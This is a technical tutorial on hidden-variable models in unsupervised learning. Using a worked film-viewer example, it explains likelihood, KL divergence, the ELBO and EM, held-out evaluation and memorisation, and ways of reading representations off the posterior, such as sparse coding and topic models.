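# Hidden-variable models in unsupervised learning: fitting the data's probability versus learning a useful representation

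## What is a hidden-variable model, and what can learning without labels aim for?

Unsupervised learning works from data without labels, such as photographs without the "dog" or "cat" labels that a supervised learner would get. One long-standing approach is to fit a hidden-variable model, a probability model in which every observed data point comes from some unobserved cause, such as the topic behind a news story or the tastes behind someone's choice of films. Some people fit these models to learn how probable each possible data point is. Others want a short, informative description of each data point that they can later give to a classifier. These are separate goals, though this is easy to forget because the same model is often used for both.

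### Two kinds of viewer

In a small example, a film service has equal numbers of two types of viewer, A and B, and offers three films, a, b and c. Each time a type-A viewer watches a film, they choose a with probability 0.6, b with 0.1 and c with 0.3, independently of their earlier choices. For a type-B viewer, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The service sees which films a person watched but not the person's type. *Provable benefits of representation learning* (Arora and Risteski, 2017) uses a larger version of this set-up, with many films, many genres and users who like several genres at once.

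The data point x is what the service observes about one viewer, here a pair of viewings such as (a, c). The hidden variable h is the viewer's type. Many papers call it a latent variable and write it as z. The parameters, written θ, are the numbers that specify the model, which here are the half-and-half split between types and the two sets of film probabilities. Only five of these numbers are free, since each set has to add up to one. In this example their values are given, but in practice they are unknown, and learning means finding good values of θ from data.

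The model has two parts. The prior, p(h), is the distribution over the hidden variable before we see the viewer's record. Here p(A) = p(B) = 0.5. The decoder, p(x|h), is the probability of the data given the viewer's type. Viewings are independent once the type is fixed, so we multiply their probabilities. For x = (a, c), this gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for type A and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for type B.

The service does not know the type, so the probability of the record itself has to average over both possibilities. This average is the marginal probability:

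p(x) = Σ_h p(h) p(x|h) = 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.105.

*From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (Chen, 2025) gives this formula for latent class analysis, a family of models that social scientists use to find groups behind people's answers to questionnaires. When h is continuous, such as a vector of real numbers, an integral replaces the sum. As Chen (2026) notes in *How Generative Models Generate*, producing new data is much easier than computing p(x), because it only requires drawing a type from the prior and then films from the decoder, without computing the sum.

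*Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019) gives two reasons to include h even though only x is observed. Simple components can combine into a complicated p(x), and the hidden variables may themselves be a useful representation of the data. The film example illustrates the first reason. Across all viewers, film a accounts for 35% of viewings, b for 35% and c for 30%. A model with no types, in which every pick is an independent draw with those shares, matches each film's popularity exactly. But it gives the pair (a, a) a probability of 0.1225, while the model with types gives it 0.185. People who watched film a once are more likely to watch it again, and the model with types captures this through the hidden type.

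### Measuring the fit

Researchers nearly always work with the logarithm of p(x). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a difference of one nat means a factor of about 2.72 in probability. For the viewings (a, c), log p(x) = log 0.105, or about −2.25 nats. Probabilities are at most one, so for discrete data the log-probability is never above zero, and a value nearer zero means the model gives the data a higher probability. The log-probability of a dataset of independent points is the sum of the log-probabilities of the points (Kingma and Welling, 2019, *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*). One viewer with (a, c) and another with (c, c) have a total log-probability of −2.25 − 2.41 = −4.66 nats. This total, with the hidden variables summed out, is the log-likelihood.

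Comparing two whole distributions takes another quantity, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

KL(p‖q) = Σ_x p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)].

The KL divergence is the average, over data drawn from p, of how far q's log-probability falls below p's, measured here in nats. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. If p is the model with types and q is the model without them, the pairs that include film c have the same probability under both and contribute nothing. The other four pairs give a divergence of about 0.067 nats per viewer. Swapping p and q gives about 0.074, so the order of the arguments matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The gap of 0.067 nats also looks tiny, given that q has no viewer types at all.

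### From the record back to the type

The decoder runs from type to films. The service would like to go the other way, and Bayes' rule does that:

p(h|x) = p(h) p(x|h) / p(x).

The result is the posterior, the distribution over the hidden variable given x. For (a, c), the posterior probability of type A is 0.5 × 0.18 / 0.105 = 6/7, about 0.86. For (c, c), both types give the same probability, 0.09, so the posterior stays at one half each. Both types are equally likely to choose film c, so seeing it chosen twice doesn't help tell them apart.

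| Viewings | p(x) | log p(x), in nats | Posterior probability of type A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, a) | 0.185 | −1.69 | 0.97 |
| (a, c) or (c, a) | 0.105 each | −2.25 | 0.86 |
| (c, c) | 0.090 | −2.41 | 0.50 |
| (a, b) or (b, a) | 0.060 each | −2.81 | 0.50 |
| (b, c) or (c, b) | 0.105 each | −2.25 | 0.14 |
| (b, b) | 0.185 | −1.69 | 0.03 |

In the last column, each viewing of film a multiplies the odds in favour of type A by six, each viewing of b divides them by six, and c leaves them unchanged. The records (a, c) and (b, c) are equally probable under the model but point to opposite types, so a record's log-probability is different from the information it carries about h.

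The names A and B are arbitrary. Swapping them throughout leaves every p(x) unchanged, so no amount of data could determine which group is A and which is B. Hidden variables are identifiable when the distribution of x determines them up to harmless changes of this kind. In *Representation learning and evaluation*, a lecture at Edinburgh, Malkin (2026) warns that the representations inside deep generative models are generally not identifiable, and that their ambiguity goes well beyond a change of names.

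With two types, Bayes' rule takes seconds to apply, but the work can grow quickly as h gets larger. If a viewer had thirty separate yes-or-no tastes, the sum for p(x) would have 2^30 terms, over a billion, for every record, unless the model had some special structure to exploit. Kingma and Welling point out that if you can compute either p(x) or the posterior, you can compute the other, because the product p(h) p(x|h) is easy to compute and dividing it by one gives the other. For models built from neural networks, typically neither can be computed in practice, so people approximate.

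### Encoders and what they are for

An encoder is a function that takes a data point and returns its representation, a value (usually a vector) used in place of the data point. For the film service, one encoder could return the posterior probability of type A, which is 0.86 for the record (a, c). Another could return the number of viewings of a minus the number of viewings of b, which is 1 for the same record. The second encoder uses no probabilities, but for pairs of viewings it separates the records exactly as the posterior does.

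A representation is useful when it helps with a downstream task, meaning a later task that was not part of the original training. Suppose the service wants to predict who will accept a special offer, and it has viewing records for a million viewers but knows the answer for only fifty. If acceptance depends on type, a classifier that starts from a good estimate of each viewer's type has very little left to learn from the fifty. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, define their field as learning representations that make it easier to extract useful information when building classifiers or other predictors.

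The standard way to measure that benefit is a linear probe. The experimenter freezes the encoder, computes representations for some labelled data and trains only a linear classifier, which compares weighted sums of each representation's entries. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025), which deals with images of dividing cells, recommends linear probes particularly when labels are scarce, because few parameters need training. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) follows a typical current protocol, training a single linear layer to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Its encoder builds on DINO, a method for learning image features without labels.

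The probe is deliberately simple. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached probes to successive layers of trained image classifiers and compared them to thermometers, because they take a reading without altering the network. In ResNet-50, the probe's error on ImageNet was 99% on the raw pixels and 31% at the deepest layer they probed. No layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, so the error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to use. A high probe score therefore means that the representation contains the relevant information in a form a linear classifier can use. A low score is harder to interpret, because the information may still be there in some other form.

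### Three things people mean by unsupervised learning

The term covers at least three aims.

One aim is to learn the distribution of the data, p(x). A Gaussian mixture is a classic method for this. It treats each point as coming from one of several bell-shaped clusters and adjusts their positions, widths and weights to make the observed points as probable as possible. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes the common approach to generative modelling as approximating the unknown data distribution with a neural network by maximising log-likelihood. The model succeeds if it estimates p(x) accurately and can produce realistic new examples.

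Another aim is finding hidden structure. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which the data vary most, and in its plain form it assigns no probability to the data. Its users are usually scientists who look at the result to get a feel for the data.

Another goal is feature learning, which seeks a map from data points to vectors that makes classification easier. Contrastive learning, for example, does this without estimating p(x). As Malkin describes it, one randomly alters each image in a batch in a way that should not matter, then trains the encoder to map each image and its altered copy to nearby vectors and different images to distant ones.

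Finding structure is often feature learning for a human reader instead of a classifier, since deciding which group an example belongs to is classification whether a person or a program does it. The aims overlap in other ways too. Bengio and colleagues show that PCA can be interpreted as a probability model, as a simple encoder–decoder pair, or as a way of finding the flat surface near which the data lie. In the lecture slides *How can machines learn without supervision?*, Arora divides the field differently, with predicting one part of x from the rest as a separate category, and remarks that it is usually unclear how to reconcile the views.

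The most important distinction is between learning the distribution and learning features. Students confuse the two because the most common algorithms for learning the distribution also compute posteriors. In expectation–maximisation, the classical method for models like the film example, the service starts with a guess at the film probabilities. It then computes each viewer's posterior, so that a viewer with record (a, c) might count as 6/7 of a type-A viewer and 1/7 of a type-B viewer. It re-estimates the film probabilities from these fractional counts and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. The service wanted only the parameters, but it also ends up with a posterior for every viewer. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) do something similar with neural networks. They train a decoder together with an encoder that approximates the posterior, maximising a computable lower bound on the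 log-likelihood, the ELBO. Because both methods produce a representation while fitting the density model, it is natural to assume that a better density model means a better representation.

That assumption needs an argument. Malkin calls representation learning a side effect of training a generative model, so there is no guarantee that the representation will be good. Bengio and colleagues state the missing premise as a general hypothesis that some of the factors that explain x also explain much of the label, so what helps in modelling x should help in predicting the label. If viewers' types have nothing to do with who accepts the offer, even a perfect model of their viewing will not help the service predict who accepts. Kingma and Welling add that when the model is wrong, as it nearly always is to some degree, and labelled data are plentiful, training a classifier directly typically gives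 fewer errors. The generative model is more likely to help when labels are few.

The two jobs can also be done separately. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) describe one such procedure in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*. It first trains an encoder using a criterion that rewards well-organised representations, then freezes the encoder and trains a decoder to reconstruct the data. Another model then learns the distribution of the representations. Buchanan and colleagues prefer this to a VAE, whose representation space they consider less structured.

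Arora and Risteski describe the usual goal of hidden-variable modelling as finding the θ that maximises the log-probability of the training data. A comparable log-probability on held-out data is taken as the sign that the learning generalises. Their alternative goal is to learn an encoder that approximately recovers the h from which each x arose, so that later classifiers can use this representation. Under the usual goal, the representation is computed after the model is fitted, and is commonly defined as the posterior mode, or maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which is the value of h at which p_θ(h|x) is highest.

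## Why maximise the log-probability of the data, and what does generalising mean here?

The standard justification for maximising the log-probability of the training data goes through KL divergence. Write p*(x) for the true distribution of the data and p_θ(x) for the model's. With n training points, the average training log-probability is

(1/n) Σ_t log p_θ(x_t).

As n grows, this average settles at its expected value under p*, which splits into two parts:

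Σ_x p*(x) log p_θ(x) = Σ_x p*(x) log p*(x) − KL(p*‖p_θ).

Only the second part contains θ, so, given enough data, the θ with the highest average log-probability is the one whose distribution is closest to the truth in KL divergence. The first part is the highest average log-probability any model can reach. For the film service it is −2.125 nats per viewer. The model without viewer types averages −2.192, and the difference of 0.067 nats is the KL divergence between the true distribution and that model.

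Because the KL divergence here averages over real data, it penalises a model far more for giving zero probability to a record that occurs than for putting probability on records that never occur. The first mistake makes the divergence infinite, while putting half the model's probability on records that never occur adds only log 2, or 0.69 nats per point.

When the model family contains the true distribution and some regularity conditions hold, maximum likelihood is consistent, meaning that the estimated θ converges to the true one as the data grow. It is also efficient, meaning that its error shrinks like 1/√n and, in the limit, no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance. If the family does not contain the true distribution, consistency holds in a weaker form, and the estimate converges to the member of the family closest to the truth in KL divergence. Cherief-Abdellatif, Douc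 and colleagues (2025), in *On the Asymptotics of Importance Weighted Variational Inference*, prove this kind of convergence even when the likelihood can only be estimated by random sampling, provided the number of samples grows with the data. Their theorem assumes a single best θ. The film model violates this assumption because swapping the names A and B gives a second θ that is just as good, but requiring type A to be the one that prefers film a fixes the problem.

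These guarantees apply to the θ that globally maximises the likelihood. Finding that θ can be NP-hard, so in practice people start from a guess and adjust it step by step to increase the likelihood.

### The ELBO and the EM algorithm

The awkward part of the climb is that log p_θ(x) is the logarithm of a sum over h. The way around it is to bring in a second distribution over h, written q(h|x), which we can choose freely. Its KL divergence from the posterior can't be negative:

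0 ≤ Σ_h q(h|x) log [q(h|x) / p_θ(h|x)].

By Bayes' rule, p_θ(h|x) equals p_θ(x, h) / p_θ(x), where p_θ(x, h) is the prior times the decoder. Since log p_θ(x) does not depend on h, it comes out of the sum, and rearranging gives

log p_θ(x) ≥ Σ_h q(h|x) log p_θ(x, h) − Σ_h q(h|x) log q(h|x).

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). It is lower than the log-likelihood by exactly the KL divergence from q to the posterior. For the record (a, c), the true log-probability is −2.25 nats. If q gives each type probability one half regardless of the record, the ELBO is −2.61 nats. If q is the true posterior, which gives the types probabilities 6/7 and 1/7, the ELBO equals the true log-probability.

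Expectation–maximisation (EM) alternates between adjusting q and θ. The E-step holds θ fixed and sets q to the posterior, which makes the ELBO equal to the log-likelihood. The M-step holds q fixed and picks the θ that maximises the ELBO. Since the log-likelihood is never below the ELBO, it can't fall during a round.

Suppose the film service has 1,000 viewers whose records occur in exactly the true proportions. It starts by wrongly guessing that type A picks film a with probability 0.5, b with 0.2 and c with 0.3, and that type B picks a with probability 0.2, b with 0.5 and c with 0.3. Under this guess, each viewing of a multiplies the odds of type A by 2.5, but the true factor is 6. The E-step then credits viewers to type A as follows.

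| Record, in either order | Viewers | Posterior probability of A under the guess | Viewers credited to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and a | 185 | 0.862 | 159.5 |
| a and c | 210 | 0.714 | 150 |
| c and c | 90 | 0.500 | 45 |
| a and b | 120 | 0.500 | 60 |
| b and c | 210 | 0.286 | 60 |
| b and b | 185 | 0.138 | 25.5 |

The credits for type A add up to 500 viewers, so the split between the types stays half and half. For the M-step, the service counts the viewings credited to type A. Film a accounts for 2 × 159.5 + 150 + 60 = 529 of these 1,000 viewings, b for 171 and c for 300, so type A's new probabilities are 0.529, 0.171 and 0.3. Type B's again mirror them. The total log-likelihood has risen from −2,154.1 to −2,142.6 nats, compared with −2,125.3 for the true model. Type A's probability for film a rises to 0.554 after a second round and 0.591 after the fifth, close to the true 0.6.

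EM's result depends on its starting guess. If the service starts with two identical types, every posterior is one half, so the M-step gives both types the same probabilities again, and the model remains equivalent to one without types.

In a variational autoencoder the encoder supplies q, which can rarely match the posterior exactly. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015) point out in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* that training therefore balances a higher log-likelihood against a smaller gap between q and the posterior. It favours models whose posteriors the encoder can easily approximate, even if they fit the data somewhat less well.

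### Held-out data and two ways to fool the training score

A high average log-probability on the training data doesn't guarantee a high average on held-out data. A model is said to generalise when the two averages are close. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for VQ-VAEs* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2025) formally defines the generalisation error of a type of autoencoder with discrete codes as the absolute difference between the expected loss on a new point and the average loss on the training points. The loss is the error in reconstructing x.

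A small gap means little unless the training score is also good. A model that gives each of the nine possible pairs of viewings probability 1/9 scores −2.197 nats on every record, old or new. Its gap is zero, but it is worse than even the model without types.

The opposite failure is a model that memorises. Suppose the service records twenty viewings per person, so that there are about 3.5 billion possible records, and trains on 1,000 viewers whose records all differ. A memorising model gives each of those records probability 1/1,000 and everything else zero. Its log-probability averages −6.9 nats per training viewer, while that of the true model, with its two types, averages only about −18.65. But almost any new viewer has a record outside the list, to which the memorising model assigns a log-probability of minus infinity. It is also a valid hidden-variable model, in which h is the number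 of a training viewer and the decoder repeats that viewer's record. No distribution gives these 1,000 records a higher likelihood, so only limits on the model family or on the training prevent maximum likelihood from choosing it.

With continuous data, the training log-likelihood may have no maximum. Here p(x) is a density, which can exceed one, so log p(x) can be positive. For example, suppose the data are 100 points from a standard normal distribution, for which the true model averages −1.42 nats per point. A mixture of two Gaussians can score arbitrarily higher on these points. One component has weight 0.99 and matches the true distribution, while the other has weight 0.01, is centred exactly on the first training point and has standard deviation σ. The density at that point is at least 0.01 / (σ√(2π)), so every tenfold cut in σ eventually adds about 2.3 nats to the total. The other 99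 points lose only about 0.01 nats each relative to the true model, because the broad component still covers them, so the training log-likelihood goes to infinity as σ approaches zero.

Held-out points lose the same 0.01 nats, so the held-out score barely moves while the gap between the training and held-out scores grows without limit. The mixture is still a decent model apart from the useless spike. But nothing stops a fitting procedure that only follows the training score from going further.

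Statisticians had long known about such spikes in finite mixtures. Mattei and Frellsen (2018), in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, proved that deep hidden-variable models have the same problem when the decoder outputs a Gaussian and a neural network sets both its mean and its variance. Their construction needs only one hidden unit. It uses any one training point as the mean for every h, and the variance shrinks towards zero when h is on one side of a plane but stays near one when h is on the other. Half of the prior then produces an ever-sharper spike on the chosen point, while the other half keeps the density at the remaining points above zero, so the log-likelihood goes to infinity. The resulting model is a single symmetric bump around one training example and is useless for generating data.

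If the decoder's variance can't go below some floor ξ, the log-likelihood of n points with d coordinates each is at most −(nd/2) log(2πξ). With yes-or-no outputs the problem never arises, because probabilities can't exceed one. Mattei and Frellsen also found signs of the blow-up in ordinary training, at least on Frey Faces, a small collection of face images. Without a floor, the ELBO appeared to diverge while the models generalised worse and worse.

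The variance floor prevents spikes in the density, but the model can still memorise the data. Mattei and Frellsen show that, with a floor or with binary outputs, some mixture of at most n components, where n is the number of data points, reaches the highest likelihood possible for any mixture. A flexible enough decoder can get arbitrarily close to that likelihood.

### Estimating the held-out score

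For the film service, computing the held-out log-likelihood means adding two terms for each record. When the sum over h is intractable, people have to estimate it, and the common estimates tend to be too low.

The ELBO on held-out data is the estimate of log p(x) that takes the least compute. It is too low by the KL divergence from q to the posterior, and this error varies from model to model. A model that gives the held-out data a higher probability can therefore have a lower ELBO than another model if its posterior is more complicated.

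Importance weighting reduces the error. It draws k values of h from q, averages their weights p_θ(x, h) / q(h|x), and takes the logarithm. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of p_θ(x), but its logarithm underestimates log p_θ(x) on average. For the record (a, c) with the half-and-half q, the weight is 0.18 when the draw is type A and 0.03 when it is type B. The expected estimate is −2.61 nats with one draw, the same as the ELBO, and −2.43 with two. The true value is −2.25. Burda and colleagues proved that adding samples never loosens the bound, and that it reaches the true value in the limit if the weights are bounded. According to Cherief-Abdellatif and colleagues, the error shrinks like 1/k times a factor that depends on how much the weights vary. That factor can be very large if q gives little probability to the values of h that explain x.

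The same methods apply to current language models with hidden variables. Language modellers usually report perplexity, the exponential of the negative log-probability per token. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) treats perplexity computed from the ELBO as an upper-bound type of estimate, because underestimating the log-probability overestimates perplexity. It presents importance weighting as the generally tighter option.

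Annealed importance sampling takes more computation but does not depend on a good q. It starts from an h drawn from the prior and passes through a long series of distributions proportional to p(h) p(x|h)^β, with β rising from 0 to 1. At each stage it updates a running weight and then moves h by random steps suited to the new distribution. Neighbouring distributions are similar, so no single step has to go from a broad prior to a narrow posterior. The final weight is again an unbiased estimate of p(x), so its logarithm is too low on average. Using more stages generally reduces this bias.

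In *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016) measured how much a model's estimated log-likelihood depends on the estimation method. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For a variational autoencoder with 50 hidden dimensions, annealed importance sampling gave an average test log-likelihood of 991 nats, importance weighting with 200,000 samples gave 826, and an older method, which smooths samples from the model into a density, gave 351. The older method also ranked this model below a smaller one that was almost 300 nats worse.

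To check annealed importance sampling, Wu and colleagues ran it on data generated by the models. The true h is known for such data, and running the procedure backwards from it gives an upper bound on the log-probability. The upper and lower bounds were within 2 nats of each other for five of six models and about 10 nats apart for the sixth. This doesn't strictly guarantee the same accuracy on real digits, but the gaps suggest errors far smaller than 165 nats.

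During training, the importance-weighted estimate of the larger autoencoder's log-probability began to fall after 200 epochs, while the annealed estimate held steady. Wu and colleagues conclude that the overfitting was mostly in the encoder. The importance-weighted estimate takes less computation, but on its own it would have suggested that the model of x was overfitting.

Scores also depend on the kind of decoder. The 991 nats came from a decoder with a fixed variance, while an autoencoder that could set its own variances scored at least 2,200 on the same images. One easy way to gain nats is to give a very small variance to pixels near the border, which are almost always black. This is a mild version of the spike, so scores on continuous data are comparable only between models with the same kind of decoder.

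### Memorisation in recent models

Memorisation is a current concern for diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it in steps. They are hidden-variable models in which the noisy intermediate versions are h, and their training loss is closely related to the ELBO. A model that reproduces its training images has the lowest possible training loss, yet large diffusion models mostly produce new images.

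Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, examined whether the length of training explains why these models don't memorise their data. They trained networks of about 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrities' faces, and measured the loss on the training images and on 2,048 held-out ones. They also generated 10,000 images at each stage of training and counted an image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

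Good images appeared after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies of training images began to appear after around 300 steps per training image, which is much later for large sets. At that rate, a model trained on 1,024 faces starts copying at about 300,000 steps, and one trained on 32,768 faces at almost 10 million. With fewer than roughly 330 faces, copying would begin before the images got good. The training and held-out losses were almost the same at first, but then the training loss kept falling while the held-out loss rose. The number of steps before this split also grew in proportion to the number of images. The split came somewhat before the first copies, so a rising held-out loss was an early sign of copying. For 32,768 faces, the two losses were still close after 11 million steps.

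Bonnaire and colleagues found that the delay before memorisation grows with the size of the training set even when every step uses every image. The delay therefore isn't fully explained by each image being repeated less often in a larger set. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) independently found that the delay grows roughly linearly with the size of the set, and recommends stopping training early. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, found the same on small colour photographs. They consider it largely settled that large diffusion models don't memorise because nobody trains them for long enough.

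Marion and Wu distinguish novelty, meaning that the samples are not copies, from fidelity, meaning that they look like real data. In their runs, the held-out loss detected copying but was a poor guide to image quality. The standard measures of image quality missed copying, because they gave almost the same values against training images and held-out images even while the model was shifting from new pictures to copies.

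A model can also memorise single points without this showing in its held-out average. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, score each training point by how much its log-probability drops when they train without it. They trained a variational autoencoder on handwritten digits slowly enough that the training and held-out losses showed no gap. One image's log-probability still rose from about −178 nats when it was left out of the training set to about −97 when it was included. The second figure is typical for images of that digit, so the training score alone would not have revealed the memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) similarly treats memorisation as strong dependence of the trained model on its particular examples. The digit result is compatible with the results on faces, because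 one odd image that the model seldom produces would barely affect a count of copies among generated images.

All these scores, on training or held-out data, depend on the model only through p(x), which is calculated by summing over h. A second model for the film service could use the whole record as h. Its prior would give (a, a) probability 0.185, (a, c) probability 0.105 and so on, and its decoder would repeat h. This model assigns every record the same probability as the model with two viewer types, so their log-likelihoods are equal on any data set, however large, even though h is a viewer's taste in the two-type model and a copy of x in this one.

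## How is a representation read off the posterior?

A fitted model gives each data point a distribution over h, while a later classifier usually needs a single vector. The common way to get one is to take the posterior mode, the value of h with the highest posterior probability. By Bayes' rule,

log p(h|x) = log p(h) + log p(x|h) − log p(x).

The last term is the same for every h, so it has no effect on which h comes out highest. The representation of x is therefore

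ĥ(x) = argmax_h [log p(h) + log p(x|h)],

where argmax means the h that makes the bracket largest. The first term favours values of h that are common under the prior, and the second favours values that make x probable. For the record (a, c), the film service compares log 0.5 + log 0.18 = −2.41 for type A with log 0.5 + log 0.03 = −4.20 for type B, and picks A.

Dropping p(x) removes the sum over h that makes the likelihood hard to compute. A search over h remains, and its difficulty depends on the model.

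### Cluster labels and linear maps

In a Gaussian mixture, h is the cluster label. The posterior mode is the label k that maximises log π_k + log N(x; μ_k, Σ_k), where π_k is the cluster's weight and N is a Gaussian density with centre μ_k and covariance Σ_k. If the clusters have equal weights and the same spherical covariance, this rule picks the nearest centre, as k-means does. Otherwise it may pick a different one. Suppose 90% of points come from a cluster centred on 0 and 10% from one centred on 4, both with standard deviation 1. A point at 2.3 is nearer to 4, but the mode assigns it to the cluster at 0, which has posterior probability 0.73.

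Niculae, Corro and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks*, present the Gaussian mixture as the discrete counterpart of factor analysis, a linear model with continuous h. Probabilistic principal component analysis is factor analysis with equal noise in every direction. Its model is x = Wh + μ + noise, where the entries of h are independent standard normal variables and the noise has variance σ². Tipping and Bishop, in *Probabilistic principal component analysis* (1999), give the posterior, which is Gaussian with

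mean (WᵀW + σ²I)⁻¹Wᵀ(x − μ) and covariance σ²(WᵀW + σ²I)⁻¹.

The posterior is Gaussian, so its mode and mean coincide, and the encoder that returns them is a linear map of x − μ. With a single hidden variable, W = 1, μ = 0 and σ = 1, the encoder returns x/2 because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. As σ² shrinks to zero, this pull disappears and the map becomes the projection of ordinary PCA. The posterior covariance is the same for every x, so a classifier needs only the mean from each point's posterior. However, maximum likelihood fixes W only up to a rotation of h, so two equally good fits can return rotated versions of the same representation.

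### Sparse coding

Sparse coding keeps the linear decoder and the Gaussian noise but uses a prior that favours values near zero. With a Laplace prior, p(h) is proportional to exp(−β Σ_j |h_j|), and finding the mode means minimising

½‖x − Wh‖² + α Σ_j |h_j|, where α = σ²β.

The first term is the error in reconstructing x from the columns of W, together called the dictionary. The dictionary often has more columns than x has entries, so many values of h reconstruct x equally well, and the second term determines which one is selected.

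The simplest case is x = h + unit Gaussian noise, with a Laplace prior of rate 1 on h. The mode minimises ½(x − h)² + |h|. For positive h the slope of this cost is h − x + 1, which is zero at h = x − 1, so x = 3 gives a mode of 2. For x = 0.8 the same formula gives −0.2, which is not positive. The cost rises in both directions from h = 0, so the mode is 0. The general rule, called soft-thresholding, moves x towards zero by a fixed amount, here 1, and stops at zero. The Gaussian prior of the previous example instead halves x, turning 3 into 1.5 and 0.8 into 0.4, so it gives exactly zero only when x is zero.

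When the columns of W overlap, no single formula gives the answer. The iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) finds it in small steps:

1. Start with h = 0.
2. Compute the part of x that h leaves unexplained, r = x − Wh.
3. Add Wᵀr / L to h, where L is at least the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW. This raises the entries whose columns resemble the unexplained part.
4. Move every entry of h towards zero by α/L, stopping at zero.
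5. Go back to step 2 until h stops changing.

With dictionary columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), a data point x = (2, 0), α = 0.5 and L = 2, the first round gives h = (0.75, 0.35). The second entry is positive because the second column partly resembles x. The following rounds give (1.02, 0.30), (1.17, 0.19), (1.28, 0.10), (1.36, 0.01) and (1.43, 0), after which h approaches (1.5, 0). As the first column accounts for more of x, less is left for the second to explain, and the penalty pushes its entry to zero. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, call this competition "explaining away".

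The mode is also used in learning W. Maximum likelihood requires an integral over h that can't be computed exactly. *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (Olshausen, 1996) showed that an existing sparse-coding algorithm amounts to replacing the integral with the value of p(x, h) at its peak, which is reasonable when the noise is small. In terms of the ELBO, this sets q to a spike at the mode. Because of this approximation, the algorithm has to rescale the columns of W. They would otherwise grow without bound, since longer columns allow smaller entries of h and so a smaller penalty. In preliminary runs, Olshausen found no significant differences in the solution when q was a Gaussian instead of a spike.

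On natural images, sparse coding learns small oriented edge detectors. According to *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), sparse coding can account for the responses of simple cells in the visual cortex. Recent work uses trained encoders called sparse autoencoders to compute sparse codes for the internal activations of language models.

### Restricted Boltzmann machines and topic models

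A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) defines the joint distribution directly, as p(x, h) = exp(xᵀWh) / Z, where Z is the sum of the numerator over every possible x and h. Neither Z nor p(x) affects the mode, which only has to maximise xᵀWh. With binary h, this breaks into one choice per hidden unit. Writing s_j for the j-th entry of Wᵀx,

p(h_j = 1|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s_j)),

and the hidden units are independent of one another once x is given. The mode sets h_j to 1 wherever s_j is positive. If a data point gives s = (2, −1), the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.27 and the mode is (1, 0). There is no explaining away here, so two units with nearly identical columns of W will switch on together.

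Topic models treat a document as a bag of words drawn from a blend of topics, each of which is a distribution over the vocabulary. The hidden variable h is the vector of topic proportions, which are non-negative and add up to one. The film service becomes a topic model if each viewer can be a blend of types. A viewer with proportion h of type A chooses film a with probability 0.1 + 0.5h, b with 0.6 − 0.5h and c with 0.3. If the prior is flat and a viewer has watched a four times, b three times and c three times, the posterior mode is h = 0.6, the value that maximises 4 log(0.1 + 0.5h) + 3 log(0.6 − 0.5h).

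The usual prior for topic proportions is the Dirichlet distribution, which adds (α − 1) log h_t to the objective for each topic t. (This α is unrelated to the sparse-coding penalty.) The prior is flat when α is 1, favours even blends when α is above 1, and favours documents with few topics when α is below 1. Sontag and Roy point out in *Complexity of Inference in Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2011) that the mode may not be meaningful when α is below 1, because (α − 1) log h_t goes to plus infinity as h_t goes to zero. For the viewer with ten viewings, the posterior density is then infinite at both h = 0 and h = 1, whatever the record contains.

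Sontag and Roy fix this problem by keeping every proportion above a small floor. They prove that each topic's proportion at the resulting mode is either close to the floor or above a definite larger value, so the mode in effect determines which topics the document contains. When they fitted a 200-topic model to abstracts from the NIPS machine-learning conference, the values of α had a median of 0.01 and a maximum of 0.135.

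### Mode, mean, sample or whole posterior

The mode is one of several ways to summarise p(h|x), and the best one depends on how the user counts errors.

When h is discrete, suppose the loss is 0 if a guess is exactly right and 1 otherwise. The expected loss of guessing ĥ is 1 − p(ĥ|x), so the posterior mode minimizes it. For the film service, with two viewings per person, guessing the mode gives the right type for 82.5% of viewers, compared with 77.3% for drawing the type at random from the posterior.

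With continuous h, an exact match has probability zero, so this argument for the mode holds only in the limit where a guess counts as right if it falls within a vanishingly small distance of the true h. Squared error is the more common measure. The expected squared error of a guess equals the posterior variance plus the squared distance from the guess to the posterior mean, so the mean is optimal. A sample from the posterior has twice the expected squared error of the mean, because the sample and the true h vary independently around the mean by the same amount.

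The table applies this to the example with unit noise and a Laplace prior of rate 1.

| x | Posterior mode | Posterior mean | Expected squared error of the mode | Of the mean | Of one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.16 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.03 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.88 |

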